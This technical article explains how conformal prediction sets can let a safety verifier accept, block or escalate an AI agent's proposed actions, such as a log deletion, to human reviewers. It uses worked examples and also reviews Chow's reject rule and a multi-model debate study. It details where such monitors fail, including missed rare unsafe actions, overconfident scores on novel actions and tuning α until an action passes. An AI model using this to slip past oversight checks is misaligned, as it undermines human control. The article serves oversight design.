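# Escalating ambiguous safety checks to human reviewers with conformal prediction sets

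## Verifiers, prediction sets and the option to escalate

A verifier is a classifier that checks whether another system's output or proposed action is safe or correct before it takes effect. Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's servers proposes to delete a directory of old log files, and the verifier gives this action a 40% probability of being unsafe. The system can then accept the action (let it run), reject it (block it), or escalate it (hold it until a person has looked at it and decided).

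If the 40% is accurate, accepting every action of this sort lets through the four in ten that are unsafe. Rejecting them all blocks the six in ten that are safe, and an agent that loses that much legitimate work is not much use. Escalation avoids both mistakes when the reviewer judges correctly, but it takes a person's time, and an agent can propose actions far faster than anyone can read them. An escalation policy has to balance the two, because sending reviewers more cases usually reduces wrong automatic decisions but always takes more of their time.

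A policy set by hand, such as accepting actions below 10%, rejecting those above 90% and escalating the rest, relies on the verifier's reported probabilities that actions are unsafe, which may not be accurate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) treats a classifier's output probabilities as a heuristic, since a model that has overfit its training data can be confidently wrong. Among actions with a reported 40%, the true share of unsafe ones might be 10% or 70%.

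Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to correct for this. It replaces the single best guess with a prediction set, which holds every label that the calibrated verifier cannot rule out. With the labels "safe" and "unsafe", the set can be a singleton ({safe} or {unsafe}), ambiguous ({safe, unsafe}) or, occasionally, empty because neither label fits. A common policy is to act automatically on singletons and escalate the rest.

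### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction, the version in general use, splits the labelled data between training and calibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) presents it for any kind of prediction.

1. Hold out n labelled items that played no part in training the verifier. These are the calibration set.
2. Run the verifier on each of them and compute a nonconformity score for the item's true label, a number that is high when the label fits the item badly. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the verifier gave to the true label.
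3. Choose an error level α in advance, for example 0.1. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one ranked ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new item, compute the score of every candidate label, and put into the prediction set each label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

Here are 19 invented calibration scores, already sorted:

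0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.82

Most of the scores are low, because this verifier usually gives the true label a high probability. The last score is high because the verifier gave that item's true label a probability of only 18%. With n = 19 and α = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th score, 0.63. For the proposed deletion, "unsafe" has probability 0.40 and so a score of 0.60, while "safe" has probability 0.60 and a score of 0.40. Both scores are under the threshold, so the prediction set is ambiguous, containing both labels, and the action goes to a human. An action with a 5% probability of being unsafe would get the set {safe}, since "unsafe" would score 0.95.

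With two labels and this score, a label stays in the set if the verifier gives it a probability of at least 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, so the ambiguous items are exactly those whose probability of being unsafe is between 37% and 63%. The hand-made policy also used a band of probabilities, but conformal prediction calculates the edges of the band from α and the verifier's record on items with known answers. The choice of α matters a good deal, as the same 19 scores show.

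| α | Rank | Threshold | Lowest probability at which a label stays in | Set for the 40% action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19th | 0.82 | 0.18 | {safe, unsafe} |
| 0.10 | 18th | 0.63 | 0.37 | {safe, unsafe} |
| 0.20 | 16th | 0.48 | 0.52 | {safe} |
| 0.30 | 14th | 0.35 | 0.65 | empty |

At α = 0.2 the deletion runs without human review. This is why the operator has to choose α beforehand. The guarantee no longer holds if someone tries values until the action goes through.

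Very small values of α require more calibration data. With 19 calibration scores and α = 0.01, the formula selects the 20th score, which doesn't exist. Angelopoulos and colleagues then treat the threshold as infinite, so every set contains every label, and the common policy would send every item to a reviewer. A finite threshold at α = 0.01 requires at least 99 calibration items.

An equivalent version of the last step makes the phrase "cannot rule out" more exact. For each candidate label, we count the calibration scores at least as large as the label's own score, add one, and divide by n + 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this a conformal p-value and prove that the prediction set consists of exactly the labels whose p-value is above α. For the deletion, two calibration scores (0.63 and 0.82) are at least as large as the 0.60 of "unsafe", which gives 3/20 = 0.15. Five are at least as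 large as the 0.40 of "safe", which gives 6/20 = 0.30. Judged by the verifier's calibration scores, "unsafe" is an unusual label for this action, but not unusual enough to discard at the 10% level.

### Why exchangeability gives the guarantee

The method guarantees that the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The proof is short and uses very little mathematics.

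If someone knew the true label of the new action and scored it in the same way as the 19 calibration items, there would be 20 scores. If only its order of arrival distinguishes the new item from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, ignoring ties. The prediction set excludes the true label only when its score is above the threshold, the 18th smallest calibration score, which would rank it 19th or 20th. This has a 2 in 20 chance of happening, so the set contains the true label with probability 18/20, or 90%. Nobody needs to know the true label in practice, because the procedure includes every label whose score is at or below the threshold, and the true label is one of those scored.

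For any n, the same count shows that the set contains the true label with probability exactly ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) when there are no ties. This is at least 1 − α and at most 1/(n+1) above it. Ties can only raise this probability. The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new item. With 20 calibration items and a 90% target, the conformal rule takes the 19th-lowest score, which gives a probability of 19/21, a little over 90%. Taking the 18th-lowest score would cover 90% of the calibration items, but the new item brings the total to 21, so the probability would be only 18/21, about 86%.

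The conformal guarantee assumes that the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order they are listed. This condition is slightly weaker than independent sampling from one source, because it also holds for draws without replacement from a fixed pool. For example, if an operator picks 20 actions at random from last week's log, has experts label 19 and calibrates on those, the twentieth is exchangeable with them. The condition fails if the labelled items are the ones that users complained about, or if they came from an earlier version of the agent that behaved differently.

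The fresh calibration set in step 1 serves the same purpose. A model tends to fit its training items too well, so their scores are lower than those of new items, and a threshold computed from them would be too low. Full conformal prediction, an older variant, avoids this problem without holding out any data. It retrains the model for every new item and every candidate label, including the new item in the training data each time. This uses the data more efficiently but takes too much computation for a large neural network.

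The proof does not assume that the verifier is accurate, that its probabilities match actual frequencies, or that n is large. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the sets depends on the score. If a verifier answers 50% to everything, every calibration score is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and every new item gets the set {safe, unsafe}. These sets contain the true label 100% of the time but give no information about which label is correct. An escalation policy with a weak verifier can therefore meet the guarantee by sending nearly all the work to reviewers.

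### An average over items and calibration sets

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over everything random in the set-up, including the choice of calibration set. If an operator draws 19 calibration items, computes a threshold and then uses it for a year, the share of that year's prediction sets that contain the true label will depend on which items were drawn, and it may not be 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of that share, a result they credit to Vladimir Vovk, one of the method's inventors. For n = 19 and α = 0.1 it is a Beta(18, 2) distribution. Its mean is 90%, but about one calibration set in twelve leads to a share below 80%, so 19 items are far too few for running a safety check, though they are enough to show the arithmetic. With 1,000 calibration items the share typically falls between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that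 about this many are sufficient for most purposes.

The guarantee is also an average over items. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B, with prediction sets that always contain the true label for group A and never for group B. The 90% guarantee holds, but it doesn't help anyone in group B. Without further assumptions, no method can in general guarantee coverage for each individual input. The guarantee also doesn't bound the share of wrong decisions among the items the system decides alone, which is probably the figure an operator cares about most.

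### Two words with two meanings

In conformal prediction, "coverage" is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. In the neighbouring field of selective classification, which studies models that may decline to answer, "coverage" is the share of items the model answers. Clearer names are "label coverage" for the first and "automation rate" for the second. The escalation rate is one minus the automation rate.

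Confusing label coverage with the automation rate causes real problems here because the two often move in opposite directions. Suppose ten new actions have unsafe probabilities of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 40, 55, 90 and 97%. With the 19 scores above and α = 0.1, the 40% and 55% actions get ambiguous sets, so the automation rate is 80%. Lowering α to 0.05 raises the guaranteed label coverage from 90% to 95%, but it also widens the ambiguous band to 18–82%, which now includes the 20% action, and the automation rate falls to 70%. At α = 0.01, label coverage is perfect and the automation rate is zero. If a vendor advertises "99% coverage", the figure could be the automation rate, meaning the verifier almost never needs a human, or the label coverage, which a verifier can reach by escalating almost every action.

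The word "reject" can also cause confusion. In the long line of work on classifiers with a "reject option", to reject an item is to withhold a prediction. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction in this way. Its classifier accepts a prediction when the set contains exactly one label and rejects when the set is empty or contains both labels. In a verifier, an "accepted" prediction may be {unsafe}, in which case the system blocks the action, while a "rejected" one may belong to an action that a reviewer later approves. For a safety check, it is better to use "reject" in its everyday sense of blocking the item, and "abstain" when the system makes no automatic decision, as when it escalates the item to a human.

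### Where the two ideas come from

The reject option is much older than conformal prediction. Chow (1957) treated the design of a machine for recognising printed characters as a problem in decision theory, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct recognitions. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he described an optimum rejection rule, which abstains when the most probable label is not probable enough, and derived a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. His analysis assumes that the probabilities are known, whereas a modern verifier only has estimates of them.

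Conformal prediction came from a different tradition. Vovk had studied under Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, where he worked on what makes a finite sequence look random. The nonconformity score descends from a measure used in that field for how atypical one element of a sequence is. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) presented one of the two earliest forms of the method, and Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders published the other in 1999. Both were forms of full conformal prediction. Papadopoulos, Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version in 2002. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in 2003, while he and Vovk were writing a book on the subject.

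## Turning a prediction set into accept, reject or escalate

With two labels there are only four possible prediction sets, so the common policy fits in a short table.

| Prediction set | Decision |
|---|---|
| {safe} | Accept |
| {unsafe} | Reject |
| {safe, unsafe} | Escalate |
| Empty | Escalate |

The reason to escalate an ambiguous set is that its two labels require opposite actions. Suppose the deletion of log files gets the set {safe, unsafe}. The system should allow the deletion if it is safe and block it if it is unsafe, but the calibration data have not excluded either label. Either action would therefore go against a label that is still possible. A reviewer may be able to exclude one label by checking something the verifier never saw, such as whether a backup of the logs exists. A singleton already excludes the label that would require the opposite action.

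### The same rule as two cutoffs

Let p be the verifier's probability that an action is unsafe. The score is still one minus the label's probability, so "unsafe" scores 1 − p and "safe" scores p. The 19 calibration scores used earlier gave one threshold for both labels, but an operator can also calibrate on safe and unsafe items separately to get a threshold q0 for "safe" and q1 for "unsafe". The prediction set contains "safe" when p ≤ q0 and "unsafe" when 1 − p ≤ q1, or equivalently when p ≥ 1 − q1.

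| | q0 = 0.7, q1 = 0.8 | q0 = 0.3, q1 = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The set contains "safe" when | p ≤ 0.7 | p ≤ 0.3 |
| The set contains "unsafe" when | p ≥ 0.2 | p ≥ 0.6 |
| Accept | p below 0.2 | p up to 0.3 |
| Escalate | p from 0.2 to 0.7 (both labels) | p between 0.3 and 0.6 (no label) |
| Reject | p above 0.7 | p from 0.6 |

So with this score, the set-based policy is just a pair of cutoffs on p. A system that used only the cutoffs 0.2 and 0.7, without computing prediction sets, would make the same decision about every action.

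The sum of the two thresholds determines whether a two-label verifier with this score can produce ambiguous sets or empty sets. If q0 + q1 is at least 1, the ranges for the two labels meet or overlap, and actions in the overlap get both labels. If the sum is less than 1, there is a gap between the ranges, and actions in the gap get neither label. The same pair of thresholds therefore never produces both ambiguous and empty sets.

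This affects the reviewers' workload in an odd way. With the 19 calibration scores and a single threshold, the escalated band changes with α as follows.

| α | Threshold | Escalated range of p | Sets in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 18–82% | Ambiguous |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 37–63% | Ambiguous |
| 0.20 | 0.48 | 48–52% | Empty |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 35–65% | Empty |

Raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 narrows the band, as expected when more errors are tolerated. But raising it further to 0.3 makes the band wider than it was at 0.1, so an operator who did this to save reviewers' time would give them more work.

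### What an empty set means

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues separate two reasons for abstaining. They call an ambiguous set an ambiguity rejection, which happens near the boundary between the labels. They call an empty set a novelty rejection, which happens where the model had little or no training data. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, similarly treat an empty set as an anomaly that needs a full manual review. Interpreting an empty set as a sign of novelty or an anomaly is a mistake when the score is one minus the predicted probability.

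The probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" add up to 100%, so when one label fits worse, the other fits better. An action comes closest to fitting neither label at p = 50%, where both score 0.5. An empty set therefore shows only that p is in the middle and that a large α has made the thresholds low. For example, the 40% deletion gets both labels at α = 0.1 and neither at α = 0.3, although the deletion is no more novel in the second case.

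Large values of α produce empty sets because calibration chooses a threshold that excludes a share α of true labels. Suppose the verifier's more probable label is right for 94% of actions, and the operator sets α = 0.1. Sets containing only the more probable label would miss the true label for just 6% of actions. To reach 10%, the threshold has to be low enough to exclude the correct label for another 4% of actions, which leaves their sets empty.

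Wang and colleagues had language models answer multiple-choice questions with ten options, and on the mathematics questions the models' final majority answer was right about 94% of the time. At α = 0.1 the final threshold was 0.126, so an option needed a probability of at least 87.4% to enter the set. Only one option can have a probability that high, so every set held one answer or none. The average size was 0.98, so about 2% of the sets were empty. At α = 0.05 the threshold was 0.740, and an option needed only 26%. If the models gave 80% to one answer, the system would answer the question automatically at α = 0.05 but treat it as an anomaly at α = 0.1.

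An action that is new to the verifier can get any prediction set. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* points out that neural networks can be overconfident about outliers. If the verifier gives an unfamiliar action a 2% probability of being unsafe, the set is {safe} and the action runs.

The novelty interpretation makes sense for scores based on distance. Suppose the score of a label is the distance from the new action to the nearest known example with that label, measured on some numerical description of actions, and calibration gives a threshold of 2 for both labels. These figures are invented:

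| Action | Distance to nearest safe example | Distance to nearest unsafe example | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing old logs | 0.4 | 3.1 | {safe} |
| Deleting a log directory | 0.9 | 1.2 | {safe, unsafe} |
| Replacing the encryption keys, never proposed before | 6.8 | 7.5 | Empty |

The two distances don't have to add up to a fixed total, so an action can be far from both labels. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a similar method, p-DkNN, which compares an input with known examples inside the layers of a neural network, computes p-values from the similarities, and uses them to reject inputs from outside the training distribution. This doesn't work with every distance-based score. If the score is the distance to the candidate label's nearest example divided by the distance to the other label's, "safe" gets 0.75 for the log deletion and 0.91 for the encryption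 keys, so the novel action looks like another borderline case. Even with plain distances, a large α will leave some ordinary actions with empty sets.

Another approach handles novel inputs separately from the prediction set. *Selective prediction-set models* trains a model to output a set or abstain, and adds a penalty for answering across the whole input space, including regions with no data. The model therefore requires a lower expected loss to answer an input where data is sparse than where it is plentiful. It can still answer a rare input whose outcome is easy to predict, which a separate outlier detector would exclude.

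This affects what a reviewer should see. If an interface marks the 40% deletion as an "anomaly", the reviewer may look for something strange in what was only a close call. With the probability score, it would be better to show p and use the same message for both kinds of set. The coverage guarantee also doesn't require escalating empty sets. Adding the more probable label to each of them can only raise label coverage, so a system could act on that label and keep the guarantee. Whether it should depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

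### Chow's rule with costs

Neither α nor the prediction set contains any information about how bad a mistake would be. Chow's decision theory starts from exactly that. Let C_miss be the cost of accepting an unsafe action, C_false alarm the cost of blocking a safe one, and R the cost of a review. If p is accurate and the reviewer always decides correctly, the expected costs are:

- accept: p × C_miss
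- reject: (1 − p) × C_false alarm
- escalate: R

The system should choose the decision with the lowest loss, so it should escalate when R is lower than the loss from accepting and the loss from rejecting. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) generalizes this rule to any number of labels and any table of losses. The classifier should make the prediction with the lowest expected loss, unless abstaining has a lower loss.

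Suppose a miss has a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.3, and p is the probability that the action is harmful. Escalating has a lower expected loss than accepting when 10p is above 0.3, or p is above 0.03. It has a lower expected loss than rejecting when 1 − p is above 0.3, or p is below 0.7. For the deletion with a 40% chance of harm, the expected losses are 4 for accepting, 0.6 for rejecting and 0.3 for a review, so it goes to a human. The range that goes to review is lopsided because a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A 5% chance of harm is therefore enough to justify a review, but a 25% chance that a blocked action was harmless is not.

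The band shrinks as reviews become more expensive.

| Cost of a review | Escalate when p is between | Decision for the 40% action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% and 90% | Escalate |
| 0.3 | 3% and 70% | Escalate |
| 0.5 | 5% and 50% | Escalate |
| 0.8 | 8% and 20% | Reject |
| 1.0 | never | Reject |

With these losses, accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss, 0.91, at p = 1/11, or about 9%. The automatic system's expected loss is highest at this point, so a review is never worthwhile if its own loss is above 0.91.

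We can also work backwards from a pair of conformal cutoffs to the losses that would justify them. The thresholds q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.8 accept an action if its probability of being unsafe is below 0.2 and reject it if that probability is above 0.7. Chow's rule gives the same result if the loss from a miss is 5 times the loss from a review and the loss from a false alarm is 3.3 times the loss from a review, which makes a miss only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the operator thinks a miss is ten times as bad, these cutoffs are far too lenient. They accept an action with a 10% chance of being unsafe, at an expected loss of 1.0, when the expected loss would be 0.9 for rejecting it and 0.3 for reviewing it. Matching Chow's band of 0.03 to 0.7 would require q1 = 0.97, which usually means choosing a much smaller α for "unsafe" than for "safe".

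Chow's rule has the opposite weakness. It accounts for the costs but needs p to be accurate, and the 3% cutoff needs very small probabilities to be accurate. If the verifier assigns a probability of 2% to a class of actions of which 8% are unsafe, the rule accepts them at a calculated cost of 0.2 each, but the real cost is 0.8. An alternative is to use the two points on a ROC curve that minimise the total cost as the cutoffs. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms, measured on labelled data. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) reports that earlier studies found this method worked better than Chow's rule on real datasets.

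The costs can also be hard to obtain. An operator may not know, for example, how many minutes of an engineer's time equal one leaked password. *MOBA* (2019) lists the need for complete cost information as a drawback of this family of rules. Franc and colleagues discuss two formulations that don't need a cost for abstaining. An operator can set the highest acceptable average cost among automatic decisions and automate as much as possible, or set the automation rate and minimize the average cost. They prove that the best strategy in every case is to abstain on the items with the highest expected cost. Only the cutoff differs, with a random choice among items exactly at the cutoff if necessary.

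| Rule | What the operator chooses | What the rule relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | α, or one α for each label | Labelled calibration items exchangeable with new ones |
| Chow's rule | Costs of a miss, a false alarm and a review | Accurate probabilities |
| Limit on average cost of automatic decisions | Costs of the two mistakes, and the limit | Items in the right order of expected cost, and a cutoff that meets the limit |
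| Fixed automation rate | Costs of the two mistakes, and the rate | Items in the right order of expected cost, and a cutoff that meets the rate |

When either mistake has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, with c below 0.5, Chow's rule abstains if no label has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) splits this rule into a separate test for each label, so that the rule abstains when every label fails. Apart from ties, this is the condition for an empty prediction set with a threshold of c. Chow's rule therefore abstains on close calls by the same condition that produces empty sets, which some conformal papers associate with novelty.

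### More than two labels

When a verifier uses finer labels than "safe" and "unsafe", as many do, a set with several labels needs a human only if those labels call for different decisions. Suppose the labels are "harmless", "mild violation" and "severe violation", and the system blocks both kinds of violation. Nobody needs to review the set {mild violation, severe violation} before the system acts, because it blocks the action either way. The set {harmless, severe violation} does need a human, because only one of its labels calls for blocking.

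Rabanser recommends that the operator fix a maximum set size and that the system defer when a set exceeds it. This is easy to implement, and part of the argument for it is that a user who may have to act on any label in the set is worse off with more of them. That is reasonable when each label needs its own response, as when each possible disease has a different treatment, but not when several labels lead to the same response. Whether a set needs review also depends on what the system does besides blocking. If the system blocks both mild and severe violations but suspends the agent's account only for severe ones, a human needs to review {mild violation, severe violation} to decide on the suspension, though the system can block the action immediately.

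The coverage guarantee carries over from labels to decisions. If we replace every label in the set with the decision it calls for, the result contains the right decision with probability at least 1 − α, because it does so whenever the original set contains the true label. However, merging labels that call for the same decision before calibrating is often safer. For example, at a threshold of 0.63, a label needs a probability of at least 37% to enter the set. If an action has probabilities of 40% for "harmless", 30% for "mild violation" and 30% for "severe violation", only "harmless" enters the set, and the system accepts an action that is more likely than not to be a violation. If we first merge the two violations into one label with a probability of 60%, both labels enter the set at the same threshold and the action goes to a reviewer.

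Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, provide a more general rule that also accounts for the loss from each decision. They work with utilities, but the idea is the same with losses. The rule finds the largest loss each available decision could incur over the labels in the set, then chooses the decision for which that loss is smallest. For example, suppose escalating to a reviewer always has a loss of 0.3. Blocking has a loss of 1 for a harmless action and 0 for a violation. Accepting has a loss of 0 for a harmless action, 0.2 for a mild violation and 10 for a severe one.

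| Set | Worst cost of accepting | Worst cost of rejecting | Cost of escalating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {harmless} | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | Accept |
| {harmless, mild} | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | Accept |
| {mild, severe} | 10 | 0 | 0.3 | Reject |
| {harmless, severe} | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | Escalate |
| {harmless, mild, severe} | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | Escalate |

The rule improves on the simple test in the second row, where "harmless" and "mild violation" call for different actions but the worst-case loss from accepting is smaller than the loss from a human review. With only two labels, the rule gives the common policy as long as a review has a smaller loss than either mistake. If a review had a larger loss than a false alarm, the system would reject ambiguous cases without asking a reviewer. The rule gives no answer for an empty set, because there are no labels to compute a worst case from.

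Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below 0.5, this rule is the best available to a decision maker who knows only the prediction set and its coverage guarantee, and who wants the best outcome that can be promised with probability 1 − α under the least favourable distribution of the data. The outcome promised at that probability is known in finance as value at risk. They contrast this decision maker with one who wants the lowest average loss. The second should use calibrated probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, as Chow's rule does.

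The choice between a worst-case rule and an average-cost rule therefore depends on the operator's goal. Average cost is the natural measure for a company whose agents take thousands of similar actions a day, because the company bears the total cost. Value at risk suits someone who needs a guarantee about most individual decisions, but it ignores the size of the losses in the remaining share α. For example, if an action has a 4% chance of being unsafe and α = 0.05, the value at risk of accepting it is zero, because accepting costs nothing with probability 96%. It is zero whether a miss costs 10 or 1,000, although the expected cost is 0.4 in the first case and 40 in the second. Unless α is very small, this is a serious limitation for a safety check, whose main purpose is to stop rare and expensive failures.

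Their other main result is that, by this measure of success, a decision maker loses nothing by working from sets instead of the full probabilities, provided the sets are designed for the decision at hand. Such sets depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. They generally differ from the sets built with the standard score, which contain every label above some probability cutoff. They turned this result into an algorithm, Risk Averse Calibration, that keeps the usual coverage guarantee. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation tasks, it gave higher utility than several existing conformal methods at the same level of safety.

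The worst-case rule can also be too cautious. In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) applied it to language models that wrote responses to students and reviews of scientific papers. They used conformal sets of plausible teaching strategies or review scores, and picked the text with the highest worst-case utility over the set. When ambiguity was high, this could make the output worse, because it favoured generic text that was tolerable under every label. Choosing by average utility tended to work better. In a verifier, escalation is the option that is tolerable under every label, so a worst-case rule with large sets will send nearly everything to the reviewers.

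### Conformal Social Choice

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues published a large test of the set-to-action policy on language models. In their system, Conformal Social Choice, three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debate a multiple-choice question over four rounds. In each round, each model receives a summary of the others' reasoning and outputs a probability for each option. The system averages the three models' probabilities and builds a prediction set, using one minus the average probability as the score. It answers automatically if the set contains one option and sends the question to a human with the remaining options if the set contains more.

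The researchers used eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, along with two other benchmarks. They calibrated on half of the questions in each subject and tested on the rest, which came to 4,158 questions for MMLU-Pro. They were concerned with wrong consensus, where the models converge on the same wrong answer through discussion. Of the 1,963 questions on which the models disagreed at first, 469 (23.9%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. Including questions on which the models agreed on a wrong answer from the start, the total was 586, so a system that acted on agreement would have got 14.1% of the 4,158 questions wrong in this way.

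At α = 0.05, the final prediction set had more than one option in 480 of the 586 cases (81.9%). The same policy would also have escalated about 1,095 of the 3,434 questions (31.9%) on which the models agreed on the right answer. Roughly three in ten of the unanimous cases in the reviewer's queue would therefore be wrong.

The average hides large differences between subjects. In chemistry the policy worked well, flagging 82.5% of the wrong agreements and 18.8% of the correct ones. In law it flagged 97.5% of the wrong ones but also 95.9% of the correct ones, which is nearly the same as sending everything to a lawyer. In mathematics it flagged 4 of the 35 wrong ones (11.4%), because the models were usually as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

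Wang and colleagues also tried letting the system answer as soon as a set became a singleton. Answers given before the final round were right 90.0–96.8% of the time, depending on the subject. In law, accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 67.9% when the system stopped as soon as the models agreed. But the law result is based on only about 30 of 551 questions, since most never reached a singleton, and in mathematics the policy did slightly worse than stopping at agreement (94.6% against 94.9%). The researchers attribute the higher accuracy to selection, as the system answers the easier questions and passes on the rest. The coverage guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, so it does not cover stopping at the first singleton. The 81.9% can't be combined with these results either, because it comes from the final round, and a system that stops early might already have given the wrong answer.

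A stricter α of 0.01 did not help, because the few questions on which the models were confidently wrong pushed the thresholds close to 1. In law, the average set grew to 9.2 of the ten options, and there were no singletons in any round.

The researchers then compared the sets with simpler rules based on a single number. One escalates when the highest average probability is below a cutoff. Another uses entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the options. For the tuned versions, the researchers chose the cutoff that automated the most calibration questions while keeping at least 95% of the automatic answers correct.

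| Rule | Wrong agreements escalated | Correct agreements escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Highest probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Highest probability below a tuned cutoff | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy above a tuned cutoff | 80.0% | 35.1% |

Wang and colleagues concede that the simple rules are comparable. The fixed cutoff of 0.95 needed no calibration data, caught nearly as many wrong agreements and escalated fewer correct ones. This is not very surprising, since their prediction sets also come from a cutoff on the same probabilities. A set is a singleton exactly when the top option is above the cutoff and the runner-up is below it.

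They see the coverage guarantee and the list of options given to the reviewer as the two remaining advantages of the conformal version. A list that cuts ten options to three can save a reviewer work. With only two labels, the list gives the reviewer no new information, because an ambiguous set contains both "safe" and "unsafe". For a binary verifier, the guarantee is therefore the only remaining advantage of conformal sets over a plain pair of cutoffs.

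## Calibrating separately for rare unsafe cases

The coverage guarantee applies to safe and unsafe actions combined, and unsafe actions are usually rare. If they make up 2% of traffic, a system can reach 95% label coverage while accepting every unsafe action.

A verifier that has learned only that 2% of actions are unsafe will report a 2% probability of "unsafe" for every action. The true label then scores 0.02 for a safe calibration item and 0.98 for an unsafe one. About 98% of the calibration scores are 0.02, so the threshold at α = 0.05 is 0.02 and every new action gets the set {safe}. These sets contain the true label 98% of the time, which exceeds the 95% the operator asked for, but the system accepts every unsafe action. Correcting the reported probabilities wouldn't help, because they already match the actual frequency.

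A verifier that does better than this can still fail badly. Suppose calibration at α = 0.05 gives a single threshold of 0.2. The system then accepts actions with p up to 20%, rejects those with p from 80%, and escalates those in between because their sets are empty. These are invented results for 10,000 actions:

| | Accepted, {safe} | Escalated, empty set | Rejected, {unsafe} | Sets containing the true label |
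|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 safe | 9,457 | 323 | 20 | 96.5% |
| 200 unsafe | 120 | 37 | 43 | 21.5% |
| All 10,000 | 9,577 | 360 | 63 | 95.0% |

Label coverage is exactly on target, but the system accepts 60% of the unsafe actions.

The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each label is. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, rearrange this average to show how the rare label can lose so much. When overall coverage is exactly on target,

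shortfall for the rare label = (share of common label ÷ share of rare label) × surplus for the common label

With 2% unsafe actions, the ratio of safe to unsafe actions is 98/2, or 49. In the table, coverage of safe actions is 1.5 points above the target, so coverage of unsafe actions is 49 × 1.5 = 73.5 points below it. The rare label is usually the one that falls below the target, although the formula allows either to do so. A verifier tends to handle common cases better, and their low scores then make up most of the calibration set and lower the threshold.

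### One threshold for each label

Class-conditional calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, gives each label its own threshold.

1. Divide the calibration set into safe items and unsafe items, using their true labels.
2. Choose two error levels, α_unsafe and α_safe.
3. Compute the scores of the n unsafe items and take the one ranked ⌈(n+1)(1−α_unsafe)⌉. This is the threshold q1 for "unsafe". Do the same with the safe items and α_safe to get q0.
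4. For a new action, include "unsafe" in the set if its score is at most q1, and "safe" if its score is at most q0.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe the procedure with one α for all labels, but the proof for each label doesn't depend on the others, so each label can have its own α.

Suppose there are 200 unsafe calibration items and α_unsafe is 5%. The rank is ⌈201 × 0.95⌉ = 191. If the 191st score is 0.94, "unsafe" stays in the set whenever p is at least 6%. If q0 is 0.55, "safe" stays in whenever p is at most 55%. The system accepts actions with p below 6%, rejects those above 55% and escalates the rest, including the deletion at 40%.

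The ranking argument for ordinary conformal prediction now applies within each label. A new unsafe action is exchangeable with the unsafe calibration items, so its set omits "unsafe" with probability at most α_unsafe. The system accepts an action only if its set is {safe}, which omits "unsafe". Therefore

P(accepted | unsafe) ≤ P("unsafe" not in the set | unsafe) ≤ α_unsafe

This bounds the miss rate, which the single threshold did not do. An empty set also omits "unsafe", but the system escalates those actions, so empty sets can only lower the miss rate. By the same reasoning, the system rejects at most a share α_safe of safe actions.

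The bound on the miss rate doesn't depend on the share of unsafe actions in the traffic. If that share rises from 2% to 4%, the bound still holds as long as the new unsafe actions resemble those in the calibration set, though the number of misses can double. The bound is also an average over all kinds of unsafe action, so if one in ten is a theft of passwords, a system could miss half of the thefts and still have an overall miss rate of 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a general version that calibrates separately for any groups fixed in advance, which would cover this case if each group had enough examples.

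Separate thresholds don't make the verifier better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. For the verifier that gives every action a 2% probability of being unsafe, q1 is 0.98 and q0 is 0.02, so both labels enter every set. The system now escalates all 10,000 actions and therefore accepts no unsafe ones.

### A day of 10,000 actions

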